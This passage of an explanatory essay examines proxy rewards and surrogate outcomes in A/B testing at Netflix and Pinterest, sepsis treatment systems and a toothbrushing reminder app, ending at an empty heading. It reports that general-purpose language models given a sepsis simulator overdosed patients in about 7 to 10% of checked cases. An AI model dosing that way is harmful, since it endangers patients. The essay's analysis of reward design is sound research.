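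Technology companies have far larger archives, because they constantly run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, went through 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 variants. They predicted each variant's effect over 63 days from the first 14 days, and report that the prediction and the direct measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. (Their own figures imply a bit less. The direct measurements were inconclusive for about 79% of variants and the predictions for about 86.5%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7.5%.)

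In most of the tests where the two results agreed, both were inconclusive. Deciding which changes to launch is harder. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% had a clear benefit at 63 days and none were clearly harmful. But relying on the index would have missed 35% of the changes with a clear benefit. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more tests would make up for the missed changes, which is feasible if each test takes two weeks instead of two months. Agreement was also fairly easy to achieve, because the 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it.

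*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to compare a new proxy with its existing one. The new proxy performed better, and the company then adopted it.

These results fit the experience of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities, who met at a workshop summarised in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Most of them thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. The exceptions tended to involve the quality of content. When Facebook removed several quality signals from its ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

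Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from archives how rare reversals are. Companies end tests with obviously bad early results, so their long-running experiments contain less evidence about harmful changes. A surrogate that works for one type of change may also fail for another. Medicine has a similar problem. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's findings from heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

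### Predicting a policy that keeps acting

The job-training programme was a single intervention. A reinforcement learning policy goes on choosing actions after the early results are in, and those later actions affect the outcome too. For an ordinary surrogate index to work for every policy, the first few days of treatment would have to settle a patient's prospects regardless of what doctors did afterwards. Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, replace this with a weaker assumption about just two policies, the old one in the records and the new one under test:

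expected later reward under the new policy, given the first h steps = expected later reward under the old policy, given the same first h steps

In the example, an old treatment works for 50% of patients and a new one for 70%. The new treatment can satisfy the assumption if patients who have improved by day five and stay on treatment do equally well from then on under either one. Its advantage is that more patients improve by day five.

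The method trains a model on the old records to predict a patient's total reward from the first h steps. It then runs the new policy on some patients for h steps, uses the model to predict each patient's total reward, and averages the predictions. Other versions give more weight to old records that resemble the new policy's patients, or correct for errors in the model. Ordinary off-policy evaluation uses past records to estimate how a policy would have performed. It can't evaluate a new drug, because no patient in the records took it.

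Nam and colleagues tested four versions on simulated patients. In the HIV simulator, which runs for 200 steps, the new policy gives no drug where the old one gave a small dose. In the sepsis simulator, which runs for 20 steps, the new policy can also use drugs that raise blood pressure. Each test used 500 patients under the new policy and several thousand old records. The table gives the prediction errors. Its last row is the true difference between the policies, which equals the error from assuming the new policy is no better than the old.

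| Prediction method | HIV, 10 steps | HIV, 20 steps | HIV, 50 steps | Sepsis, 2 steps | Sepsis, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softer surrogates (range of four versions) | 68.2–71.5 | 50.6–67.2 | 53.9–58.2 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Assume the latest reward continues | 404.4 | 400.6 | 31.8 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Assume no change from the old policy | 67.9 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The paper labels its error values mean squared errors, but they look like plain differences. The new HIV policy's true value is 404.87, and methods that predicted values near zero have errors of about 404. If the errors are plain differences, the sepsis results are good. After four steps, the predictions were about as accurate as following 500 patients to the end. The HIV results are much weaker. The method did no better than assuming no change after ten steps, and it did worse than simply extending the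 latest reward after 50.

Nam and colleagues point out that no method can work without such an assumption, since two policies could look identical until the last step and then diverge. The drugs in CAST would probably have violated their assumption. A patient who had few extra beats because of flecainide had worse prospects than an untreated patient with equally few, but a model trained on untreated patients would have made the same prediction for both.

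### Why optimising a proxy is harder on it than measuring it

In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The usual summary of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a second invented drug cuts arrhythmia only to 20% but isn't toxic. The index correctly predicts 4.0% mortality, so anyone who tested only this drug would find that the proxy worked well. But someone choosing between the two drugs by predicted mortality would pick the toxic one, because its predicted figure is 3.5%, and 7.5% of the patients would die. A search for the best score favours good options, but it also favours options whose scores overstate how good they are. The more options it covers, the more likely it is to find an overrated one. Reinforcement learning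 is a search of this kind, over a huge number of possible behaviours.

Optimisation can also change the relationship that made the proxy useful. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted sales. Clickbait attracts clicks from people who aren't interested in the product, so those clicks don't predict sales in the same way. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave a similar example. Engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, but a team then raises the day-7 figure by sending users a notification every seven days.

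Optimising a surrogate can still work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares policies for choosing which customers to target. A policy trained on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue detectably beat the company's existing approach, but one trained on revenue over the first one to six months did not.

### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Pinterest, an app for browsing and saving images, has put proxies for long-term outcomes into the systems that rank what users see. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how it chose them. The goal was retention, meaning that users keep coming back. Retention takes weeks to observe and is hard to trace to any one recommendation, so the team looked for behaviour within a visit that predicted it.

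The team took people who had used the app on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and tried to predict who would use it on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% did. People who saved images and explored related ones in depth were more likely to become active. Clicks and brief looks at many topics also seemed to predict this at first, but after the team adjusted for how many images a person had seen, they predicted the opposite. The model was only moderately accurate. Given one person who became active and one who didn't, it would rank them correctly 65 to 70% of the time.

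The team built three downstream rewards from this. The first is a discounted sum of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation during the same visit. The second penalizes images that people open and abandon almost at once, and the third rewards engagement with topics outside a person's established interests. The main ranking system predicts these rewards for each image, alongside immediate reactions such as clicks, and ranks images largely by a weighted sum of the predictions, without using full reinforcement learning.

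In three- to four-week A/B tests on the home feed, the reward for downloads and screenshots raised successful sessions by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. A session counts as successful if the user does at least one of several things, such as saving, searching or opening an image. The reward for new topics raised successful sessions by 0.1% and the share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of use by 0.18%. These gains are small, but on a platform this large even 0.1% is a lot of people.

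The first penalty for abandoned images counted any image closed within a second. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention was drifting down among less regular users, who open and close images faster even when they are interested. The team cut the threshold to half a second for these users. In a month-long test, successful sessions rose by 0.16%, time in the app rose by 0.35%, and retention no longer drifted down. Without the longer measurement, the team would have kept a proxy that worked against its target for part of the population.

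Retention is a longer-term measure than clicks, but it can still differ from well-being. It counts a user who finishes planning a kitchen on Pinterest and leaves happy as a loss, and one who scrolls every night out of habit and regrets it as a success. Users hid and reported fewer images under the revised penalty, which suggests that they found less to dislike. But Wang and colleagues did not ask people whether their time on the app was good for them, so we can't tell from the tests whether users valued the service more or just found it harder to stop using.

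## Sepsis treatment: rewarding survival, the next lab result, or both

Whether a patient survives is the most important outcome in intensive care, and it is easy to record. But it is known only once per patient, days or weeks after the decisions that affected it. Designers of treatment systems can reward survival, lab results that change within hours, or both.

Sepsis, in which an infection causes life-threatening organ failure, has become the usual test case. It kills more than 270,000 people a year in the United States (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*).

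### One outcome for a dozen decisions

Doctors treat the falling blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs without enough blood. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* that too much fluid may restore blood pressure quickly but later cause fluid to build up in the lungs or harm the kidneys. So doctors keep adjusting both doses, often for days.

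Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, the best-known reinforcement learning system for sepsis treatment, in 2018. It learned from hospital records divided into four-hour steps. At each step it chose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, 25 options in all. Its reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with no intermediate rewards. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning in medicine, notes that the AI Clinician judged survival at 90 days and calls this choice simplistic.

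A survival-only reward measures the right outcome but gives the system very little to learn from. Wu and colleagues' records cover 20,092 stays in intensive care and about 234,000 four-hour steps, so the system would get about one result for every dozen decisions. Survival is also a noisy measure of how good the treatment was. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, observe that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care. The system can then learn to favor or avoid doses that made no difference, which Xu, Habib and colleagues call superstitious learning.

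The alternative is to reward lab results and bedside scores. The SOFA score rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, so the worst possible total is 24. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Both can change from one step to the next, so the system gets feedback on nearly every decision. But a treatment could improve them without saving lives, just as the heart-rhythm drugs reduced extra beats without saving lives. If designers reward survival as well, they have to decide how to weigh a change in lactate against a change in the risk of death.

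### The exchange rates in a published mixture

Wu and colleagues built SepsisAgent, a language model that proposes doses, tries them on a simulator trained on patient records, and then chooses. Its reward for each four-hour step is:

step reward = −0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate) − 0.025 if SOFA is above zero and hasn't changed

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so lactate can add or subtract at most 2 at each step. At the end, survival adds 15 and death subtracts 15. Breaking treatment guidelines subtracts 10, and querying the simulator without ever deciding subtracts 5. Finally, the program multiplies the total by 0.1 and limits the result to between −2 and 2.

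The paper gives the readings of one patient over 24 hours, from which the step rewards follow.

| Hours | SOFA | Lactate (mmol/L) | Reward from SOFA | Reward from lactate | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 10 → 9 | 3.9 → 3.3 | +0.125 | +1.074 | +1.199 |
| 4–8 | 9 → 8 | 3.3 → 3.1 | +0.125 | +0.395 | +0.520 |
| 8–12 | 8 → 6 | 3.1 → 3.1 | +0.250 | 0 | +0.250 |
| 12–16 | 6 → 6 | 3.1 → 3.1 | −0.025 | 0 | −0.025 |
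| 16–20 | 6 → 8 | 3.1 → 1.5 | −0.250 | +1.843 | +1.593 |
| 20–24 | 8 → 8 | 1.5 → 1.5 | −0.025 | 0 | −0.025 |
| Total | | | +0.200 | +3.312 | +3.512 |

Lactate supplies 94% of the total reward. The reward is highest for hours 16 to 20, even though the patient's SOFA score, which measures organ failure, worsened by two points in that period. A 0.1 fall in lactate, the smallest change these readings can show, earns 0.20, which outweighs a one-point change in SOFA.

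Wu and colleagues cap the lactate term so that it won't dominate the final outcome, and the cap works for a patient who is certain to live or die. But treatment usually shifts the odds. Survival and death are 30 points apart in the reward, so one percentage point in the chance of survival is worth 0.30 points. The lactate fall between hours 16 and 20 is worth as much as about six percentage points of survival. A system trained on this reward should trade survival for lactate at that rate, and nothing in the paper suggests that anyone chose the rate on purpose.

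In the same study, Wu and colleagues gave general-purpose language models access to the simulator. These models tended to prioritize a quick recovery in blood pressure and overlook the dangers of too much drug or fluid. Four people trained in emergency medicine checked the failures in a sample of 241 cases and confirmed overdosing in 7.1% to 10.3% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.8% for SepsisAgent. SepsisAgent had also learned from doctors' decisions and from penalties for breaking guidelines, so the difference can't be attributed to the survival term alone.

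### OVISS: when to add a second drug

OVISS, a high-profile study by Kalimouttou and colleagues, trained a system to decide when to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Doctors normally give the vasopressor norepinephrine first and may add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, but guidelines are vague about when. The system was trained on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and chose every hour whether to start vasopressin. Each record ended when the patient had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, left intensive care, or reached 120 hours.

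The reward combined five components: death in hospital, lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and the norepinephrine dose. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a summary on a critical-care website, lists the points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20, in the final hour of the record |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| SOFA falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure recovers to at least 65 mmHg over the next four hours | +1 |
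| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

The penalty for death is applied in the last recorded hour, so it comes at most 120 hours after any decision. How much it counts in evaluating that decision depends on the discount factor γ, which OVISS set at 0.99 per hour.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 120 hours away | What the 20-point penalty comes to |
|---|---|---|---|
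| 0.99 | 100 hours | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| 0.95 | 20 hours | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 10 hours | 0.000003 | 0.00006 |

With an hourly discount factor of 0.95, the penalty for a death five days away is worth less than one twentieth of the point given for surviving the next hour. The penalty still matters for patients who die early, since it keeps 54% of its weight when death is 12 hours away.

Kalimouttou and colleagues then compared the learned rule with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients in three other sets of records, from 227 hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of them, but doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started earlier, after a median of 4 hours instead of 5, and at a lower norepinephrine dose, 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. When doctors' hourly decisions agreed with the rule, the odds of death in hospital were lower (adjusted odds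 ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing a machine to do the kidneys' work were about half as high, and the odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

The result depended on the design of the reward. When the researchers lowered γ to 0.95, the odds ratio rose to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11, which includes 1 (no effect). This would be expected if the long horizon helped, but the interval overlaps so much with the one for the higher γ that the difference could be due to chance. The benefit also lost statistical significance when they weighted all components of the reward equally, or when they used two-hour steps.

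Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) use OVISS as the example in *ABC’S of AI*, their guide for clinicians. They criticize the study for trying only values of γ that heavily favour the long term, and would like to see 0.5 to 0.7. This criticism seems mistaken when each step is one hour, because the effective horizon is only ten hours at γ = 0.90 and would be two hours at 0.5.

They have a better case on the points themselves, because small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death. With the points that The Bottom Line lists and γ at 0.99, the system earns about 21 points for hours survived if a patient leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours. If a patient stays in shock for 120 hours and then dies, it earns about 64, even after the penalty. The bonus for SOFA could make this worse. If the system checks every hour whether the score will be lower six hours later,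 a single lasting improvement earns 3 points about six times, which nearly cancels the penalty for death. The Bottom Line also objects to this double counting, because the learning algorithm already looks several hours ahead.

Murray and colleagues suggest a test in which the small rewards can never exceed the penalty for death. The equal-weights test instead made death count for less.

### Judging a policy from old records

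No doctor followed the OVISS rule or the AI Clinician in these studies. The evidence comes from off-policy evaluation, that is, from estimates based on past records. The most common method in this field, weighted importance sampling, gives each patient a weight ρ (rho) and then averages their total rewards G:

ρ = product over all steps of (chance that the new policy picks the action taken) / (chance that doctors pick it)

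estimated value = sum of ρ × G / sum of ρ

Suppose doctors give vasopressin to 20% of patients in some condition and the new rule always gives it. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, representing themselves and four untreated patients, who get a weight of zero. This works if the treated patients are otherwise like the untreated ones. If doctors chose them for a reason that isn't in the records, such as how ill they looked, they don't represent the untreated patients and the estimate is biased. This is called confounding, and adding more records of the same kind doesn't remove it.

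Long treatments are also hard to evaluate because the weights multiply across steps. Suppose a policy always picks one definite action and agrees with doctors 80% of the time. Over 18 steps, only about 2% of patients will have treatment that matches the policy throughout, and the estimate depends entirely on those patients. In OVISS, the rule and the doctors both started vasopressin at some point in 2,362 patients, but in the same hour in only 338. The Bottom Line adds that the method gives little weight to cases where the rule and the doctors disagree, which are probably the difficult ones.

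How the AI Clinician compares with doctors depends on the evaluation method. Wu and colleagues evaluated it in three ways on the same 725 test cases. Under weighted importance sampling, it scored far higher than doctors (9.94 against 5.27). Under a version that applies the weights step by step, it scored lower (9.88 against 10.82). A third method, which also uses a model of future rewards, gave it a small lead. The AI Clinician also recommended a high dose of vasopressor for patients whose blood pressure was already high in 2.34% of its decisions, against 0.19% for doctors. *Position* finds that studies in the field differ in how they describe patients, what they reward and how they evaluate policies, so it is hard to say how much any of them improves on ordinary care.

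Kalimouttou and colleagues checked for confounding in several ways. The rule did not predict whether a patient died in an odd or an even hour, which it shouldn't if the analysis is sound. They also calculated that a hidden factor could explain the result only if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by more than 45%, which is not a large effect. The records didn't show where the infection was or when doctors got it under control, and Murray and colleagues add that the study left out whether patients got the right antibiotics in time. They also note that pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a much smaller benefit, with a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04).

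OVISS beat three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7. But Murray and colleagues think these rules start vasopressin too late to be realistic, and propose a threshold of 0.25 instead. A learned rule would look good against such late rules even if all it did was start the drug earlier than usual. A doctor might get the same benefit, if there is one, by using a single threshold.

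### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

There is a way to reward intermediate progress that cannot distort the goal. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential Φ (phi), a number that rates how promising each state is, and adds this to the ordinary reward at every step:

bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

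Over a whole treatment of T steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything in the middle cancels:

discounted sum of bonuses = γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The first state is fixed before the system acts, so if the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever a treatment can end, the bonuses add up to the same number for every policy. They can speed up learning by giving the system feedback at each step, but they don't change which policy is best.

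This would stop the walker in Knox's grid, who collected a point for every step towards the goal, from repeatedly stepping away and back. With a potential, stepping away loses as many points as stepping back gains. Neither of the sepsis mixtures has this property. OVISS rewards a fall in SOFA but doesn't penalize a rise. SepsisAgent rewards falls and penalizes rises, but its tanh compresses large changes more than small ones. If a patient's lactate jumps by 3 in one step, the system loses 1.99. If it then falls back in six steps of 0.5, the system gains 5.55, although the lactate is only back where it started.

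This guarantee also means that shaping can't correct a bad goal. If the underlying reward is survival alone, a shaped system will still choose an aggressive treatment that slightly raises the chance of survival, however much lasting harm it causes.

### Mortality as the judge of a reward

Xu and colleagues give this as their reason for dropping the guarantee. In their system, medR, a language model writes the reward function as a computer program. The function takes the form of potential-based shaping but isn't added to a reward for survival. The potential is high when vital signs and lab results are near normal and the measurements are recent, and it shrinks as the stay goes on. A separate term penalizes each dose.

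Xu and colleagues use mortality only after generating many candidate rewards. They check each one against the records, partly by whether patients with higher total rewards were more likely to survive. They argue that death is too noisy a signal to learn from but is good enough for evaluating the candidates. Evaluation can compare thousands of patients at once, whereas learning requires working out which dose made the difference in each patient.

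To test this, they trained policies on each type of reward and scored them by weighted importance sampling.

| Reward used in training | Agreement with doctors, among survivors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 25.4% | −45.3 |
| SOFA only | 27.5% | −13.1 |
| Mixture | 27.5% | −17.7 |
| medR | 27.7% | −12.4 |
| Doctors' own decisions | | −54.5 |

Survival-only training did worst of the four. But the values in the last column are scores from another reward function, not death rates. A different language model wrote that function, and even the survival-only policy scores higher on it than doctors do. The differences in agreement are about two percentage points, and agreeing with the doctors of patients who survived is weak evidence of good treatment if, as Xu and colleagues say, some patients survive despite their treatment. So the table supports the claim that survival is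 hard to learn from, but it doesn't show which policy would save more people.

Judging rewards by mortality also has the weakness seen in the heart-rhythm trial. A reward can track survival closely in past records and still mislead once a system starts to maximise it. Xu and colleagues give a sample reward for sepsis that appears to have this problem. Its potential can't exceed 1 and halves every 48 hours. Because of the cancellation described above, a patient's health can add at most 0.17 to the total for a treatment that lasts 72 hours. The lowest dose of a single drug subtracts 0.0625 per hour, so three hours of it at the start subtract 0.19. Under this reward, withholding all treatment scores better than treating such a patient for three hours, even if the untreated patient dies. The learning method keeps to actions that doctors took in similar situations, which probably prevents the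 most harmful choices. But Xu and colleagues do report that their policies give lower doses than the others, which they count as a strength.

### Who answers for a death after discharge

Xu and colleagues trained their survival-only policy using death before leaving intensive care instead of death within 90 days. They argue that a system should be judged only on outcomes it can control. If it is penalised for a death 60 days after discharge, it may wrongly learn that stabilising patients and sending them home was a mistake, and become too cautious.

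This has some merit, because patients can die within 60 days for reasons that have nothing to do with a vasopressor dose, including a fall, a new infection or poor care in a nursing home. But deaths unrelated to the treatment affect all policies about equally, so they only add noise to the signal, which data from more patients can reduce. Leaving out deaths that do result from the treatment, for example because too much fluid damaged the kidneys, biases the signal, and more patients don't correct that. The sepsis system also chooses only doses, not when patients are discharged, so it can hardly learn to delay discharge. The shorter window has a flaw of its own, because it counts someone who leaves intensive care and dies on the ward the next day as a full success.

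Clinical researchers routinely judge early treatment by much later results. The ARISE FLUIDS trial randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to more fluid or to earlier vasopressors. The assigned treatment lasted 6 to 24 hours, but the main outcome was days alive and out of hospital up to day 90, according to St Emlyn's *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*. Critical Care Reviews' *ARISE FLUIDS* explains that this measure also reflects illness and readmission, which a count of deaths would miss.

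Random assignment makes later care similar in both groups of a trial, but in hospital records, patients who got different doses may also have lived in different circumstances after going home. The argument from scope of control therefore gives some reason not to train on 90-day survival from records, but little reason not to use it as a test. Xu and colleagues already evaluate their reward with a separate measure, so they could keep their short-term reward and test it against 90-day survival. Rewarding a distant outcome doesn't require a γ close to 1, since the designer can attach the 90-day result to the last decision, much as OVISS does with death.

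Other designers have tried a compromise. *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, an appendix to a study of intensive care, lowers the penalty for death over time, from 150 points on days 3–7 to 10 points on days 14–28. The system earns up to 150 points when a survivor leaves intensive care quickly and another 150 when the survivor goes home. If a patient came from a care facility and returns to one, the system earns only 10 points instead of the second 150. The system therefore gains less from saving that patient, which is an implicit moral judgement.

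Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, learn rewards from the summaries doctors write at the end of a hospital stay instead of setting points by hand. A language model reads each summary and grades the patient's course from 1 (a rapid and possibly avoidable death) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). The system then learns a reward for each step so that patients with better grades get higher totals. Tan and colleagues report that the resulting policies were associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support, while mortality was about the same as with outcome-based rewards.

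This scheme ranks every survivor above everyone who died, but the steps between grades are equal. Going from death after a long illness to survival with severe damage counts as much as going from a partial recovery to a good one. Many patients might value the first improvement more than the second, or less. The doctors who wrote the summaries had also often made the treatment decisions themselves, so they may have described the treatment as going better than it did.

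### A randomised test of earlier vasopressin

A randomised trial can avoid the confounding in OVISS, and one is under way. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the VASSPR trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Every month, each hospital switches between adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and waiting until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days, and death within 90 days is an exploratory outcome.

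The trial was due to stop enrolling patients in July 2025, but no results appear to be out yet. ClinicalTrialsFind's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the official registry entry from May 2026, still lists it as active, and BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* gives December 2027 as the completion date.

VASSPR compares two fixed thresholds, so it can show whether starting earlier helps on average, but not whether the OVISS rule picks the right moment for each patient. It may also be slightly too small to reliably detect an effect the size of the one in OVISS. Peltan and colleagues planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. An odds ratio of 0.81, as in OVISS, would lower mortality only to about 28.5%.

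## Toothbrushing reminders: a penalty for messages that wear people out

Oralytics is an app that reminds people to brush their teeth. Its designers worried that people who got too many reminders might start to ignore them. The sepsis systems learned from thousands of records that included deaths, the long-term outcome that mattered, but the Oralytics designers had no data on the long-term harm they were worried about. They guessed how large it would be and subtracted that guess from the reward.

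Each participant gets an electric toothbrush that records their brushing. Twice a day for 70 days, the app decides whether to send a prompt before the person's usual morning or evening brushing, making 140 decisions per person. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) lists the kinds of prompt: news that the person has won a gift, news of a gift to their favourite charity, and either a question and answer or feedback on earlier brushing.

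### Why the designers chose a bandit

In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain why they used a bandit algorithm, which ignores how an action changes later situations. Full reinforcement learning would have to learn how each prompt affects a person's response to later prompts, and brushing is so erratic that 140 decisions per person are too few for that. In ROBAS 3, an earlier study without prompts, 31 people skipped 53% of their brushing sessions. Their average score was 63 seconds, with a standard deviation of 75. The algorithm also had to run reliably by itself, because the team couldn't easily change it once a clinical trial had started.

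A later paper, *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), adds a more general reason. When data are scarce, planning with a discount factor γ below the true one can lead to better actions, because estimates of later effects are mostly noise. A bandit is the extreme case because it sets γ to 0.

But a plain bandit, which maximises only immediate brushing, would send too many prompts. The designers assumed that a prompt either improves the next brushing session or makes no difference to it. If so, the bandit has no reason to hold back a prompt, and it would send one for even a one-second gain in brushing. If each extra prompt makes people a little less responsive, they will brush less in later sessions, which the bandit doesn't take into account.

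### The target and the penalty

The true target is the total of a brushing score Q over the 70 days. For each session, in seconds:

Q = min(brushing time − time spent pressing too hard, 180)

Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds, and the cap means the algorithm gets no extra reward when people brush for longer than 180. The designers also considered rewarding how evenly people brushed across the mouth, but in a pilot the equipment captured this in only about 82% of sessions.

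The algorithm trains on a different quantity:

R = Q − C

C is zero if the app sends no prompt. If it sends one:

C = ξ₁ × [B̄ > 111 and Ā > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [Ā > 0.8]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. B̄ is the person's average brushing score over the last 14 decisions (one week), and Ā is the share of those decisions at which the app sent a prompt. The penalties ξ₁ and ξ₂ (xi) are measured in seconds of brushing.

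The first part applies only to people who already brush well, because the designers expected prompts to annoy them sooner. The figure of 111 seconds was the median brushing time in ROBAS 2, another earlier study. The second part applies to everyone. Experts on the team chose 0.5 and 0.8 to represent prompts at roughly half and four fifths of recent decisions.

Both averages give recent decisions more weight. Each decision counts 13/14 as much as the one after it, so the latest has about 11% of the total weight and the oldest about 4%. Suppose two people both average 120 seconds and received seven prompts in the past week, but one got them all in the first half of the week and the other in the second half. Ā is about 0.37 for the first person, which is below the first threshold, and about 0.63 for the second, which is above it.

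The deployed version used ξ₁ = 80 and ξ₂ = 40. If another prompt would add 10 seconds to the next session, sending it changes the reward by 10 − 80 = −70 for the first person and by +10 for the second. The table gives the penalty for every combination.

| Recent prompts (Ā) | Average score up to 111 seconds | Average score above 111 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.8 | 0 | 80 |
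| Above 0.8 | 40 | 120 |

A penalty of 80 seconds almost rules out prompts for good brushers, because someone who averages 111 seconds can gain at most 69 on average before reaching the 180-second cap. In practice the restriction is weaker, because the algorithm predicts rewards with a linear formula, which can't reproduce a sudden threshold and so spreads the penalty over neighbouring situations. The designers also kept the chance of sending a prompt between 20% and 80% at all times so that they could analyse its effects afterwards.

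### How the penalty stands in for the future

Full reinforcement learning handles delayed harm through the Bellman equation, the same split between reward now and discounted later value that Pitis's proof uses. According to this equation, the app should send a prompt only if:

immediate gain > γ × (future value without the prompt − future value with it)

The right-hand side is the amount of later brushing that the prompt costs. If a prompt today makes each of the next ten prompts two seconds less effective, it comes to about 20 seconds, ignoring the discount. A plain bandit treats it as zero. When the bandit trains on Q − C instead, its best policy is to send a prompt only if:

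immediate gain in Q > C

So C takes the place of the future loss. Trella and colleagues call it a "crude proxy" because it has only a few values, all set in advance, whereas a full method would estimate the loss from data for every situation.

Unlike the potential-based shaping described for sepsis, which speeds up learning but leaves the best policy unchanged, the Oralytics penalty is meant to change which actions the bandit chooses. Without it, those choices would be wrong over 70 days. The designers still judge the algorithm by total brushing, without subtracting the penalty, so annoyance counts against it only if it makes people brush less.

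C also can't be negative, so it can't represent later benefits from prompts, such as building a habit. If prompts have such benefits, even a plain bandit would send too few.

### Tuning the penalty in simulation

Neither ROBAS study had sent any prompts, so the designers had no data on how people respond to them, either immediately or later. They built a simulated person from each of the 13 participants then in the ROBAS 3 data and added invented effects of prompts. A prompt could make a simulated person more likely to brush and to brush for longer. If the person had received too many prompts, prompts lost some or all of their effect for a week. After that week, the person recovered if the app had cut back on prompts, and otherwise became even less responsive.

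The designers tried penalties from 0 to 180 seconds for both ξ₁ and ξ₂, with 72 simulated people per trial and 100 trials for each combination. They looked at the average person's total brushing and at the 25th percentile, to see how the worse brushers fared. Setting both penalties to zero gave the worst result on both measures, whether prompts lost 20%, 50% or all of their effect. The best penalties tended to be larger when prompts lost more of their effect. For the worse brushers, the best ξ₁ was zero, since they rarely brushed well enough for it to apply. Trella and colleagues chose 100 seconds for both penalties as a compromise.

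These simulations are weaker evidence than they look, because the simulated people became less responsive under the same conditions that trigger the penalty (the same thresholds of 111 seconds, 0.5 and 0.8). The results show that a penalty helps if the experts are right about when prompts wear people out, but not whether the experts are right, or how much harm the penalty would do if real people had different thresholds or none.

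The designers then got their first real data from a pilot with nine people, and it didn't fit their assumptions. People who had recently received more prompts brushed for longer, which suggested that no penalty was needed. Prompts also seemed to make the next session worse. On an otherwise typical morning when the person hadn't opened the app the day before, the estimated effect of a prompt averaged −57 seconds. The team called this negative effect "nonsensical" and set the algorithm's starting estimate of the effect to zero. They also had less confidence in the finding about frequent prompts, because it came from the same data. They kept the penalty but reduced its two values from 100 each to 80 and 40.

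The pilot had only nine people, so distrusting it was reasonable, but that left the penalty based almost entirely on expert opinion. The penalty's exact size may not have mattered much. In the final round of simulations, which used 31 simulated people as models and assumed smaller effects, the average score varied by only about one to three seconds per session across the whole range of penalties.

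### What happened in the trial

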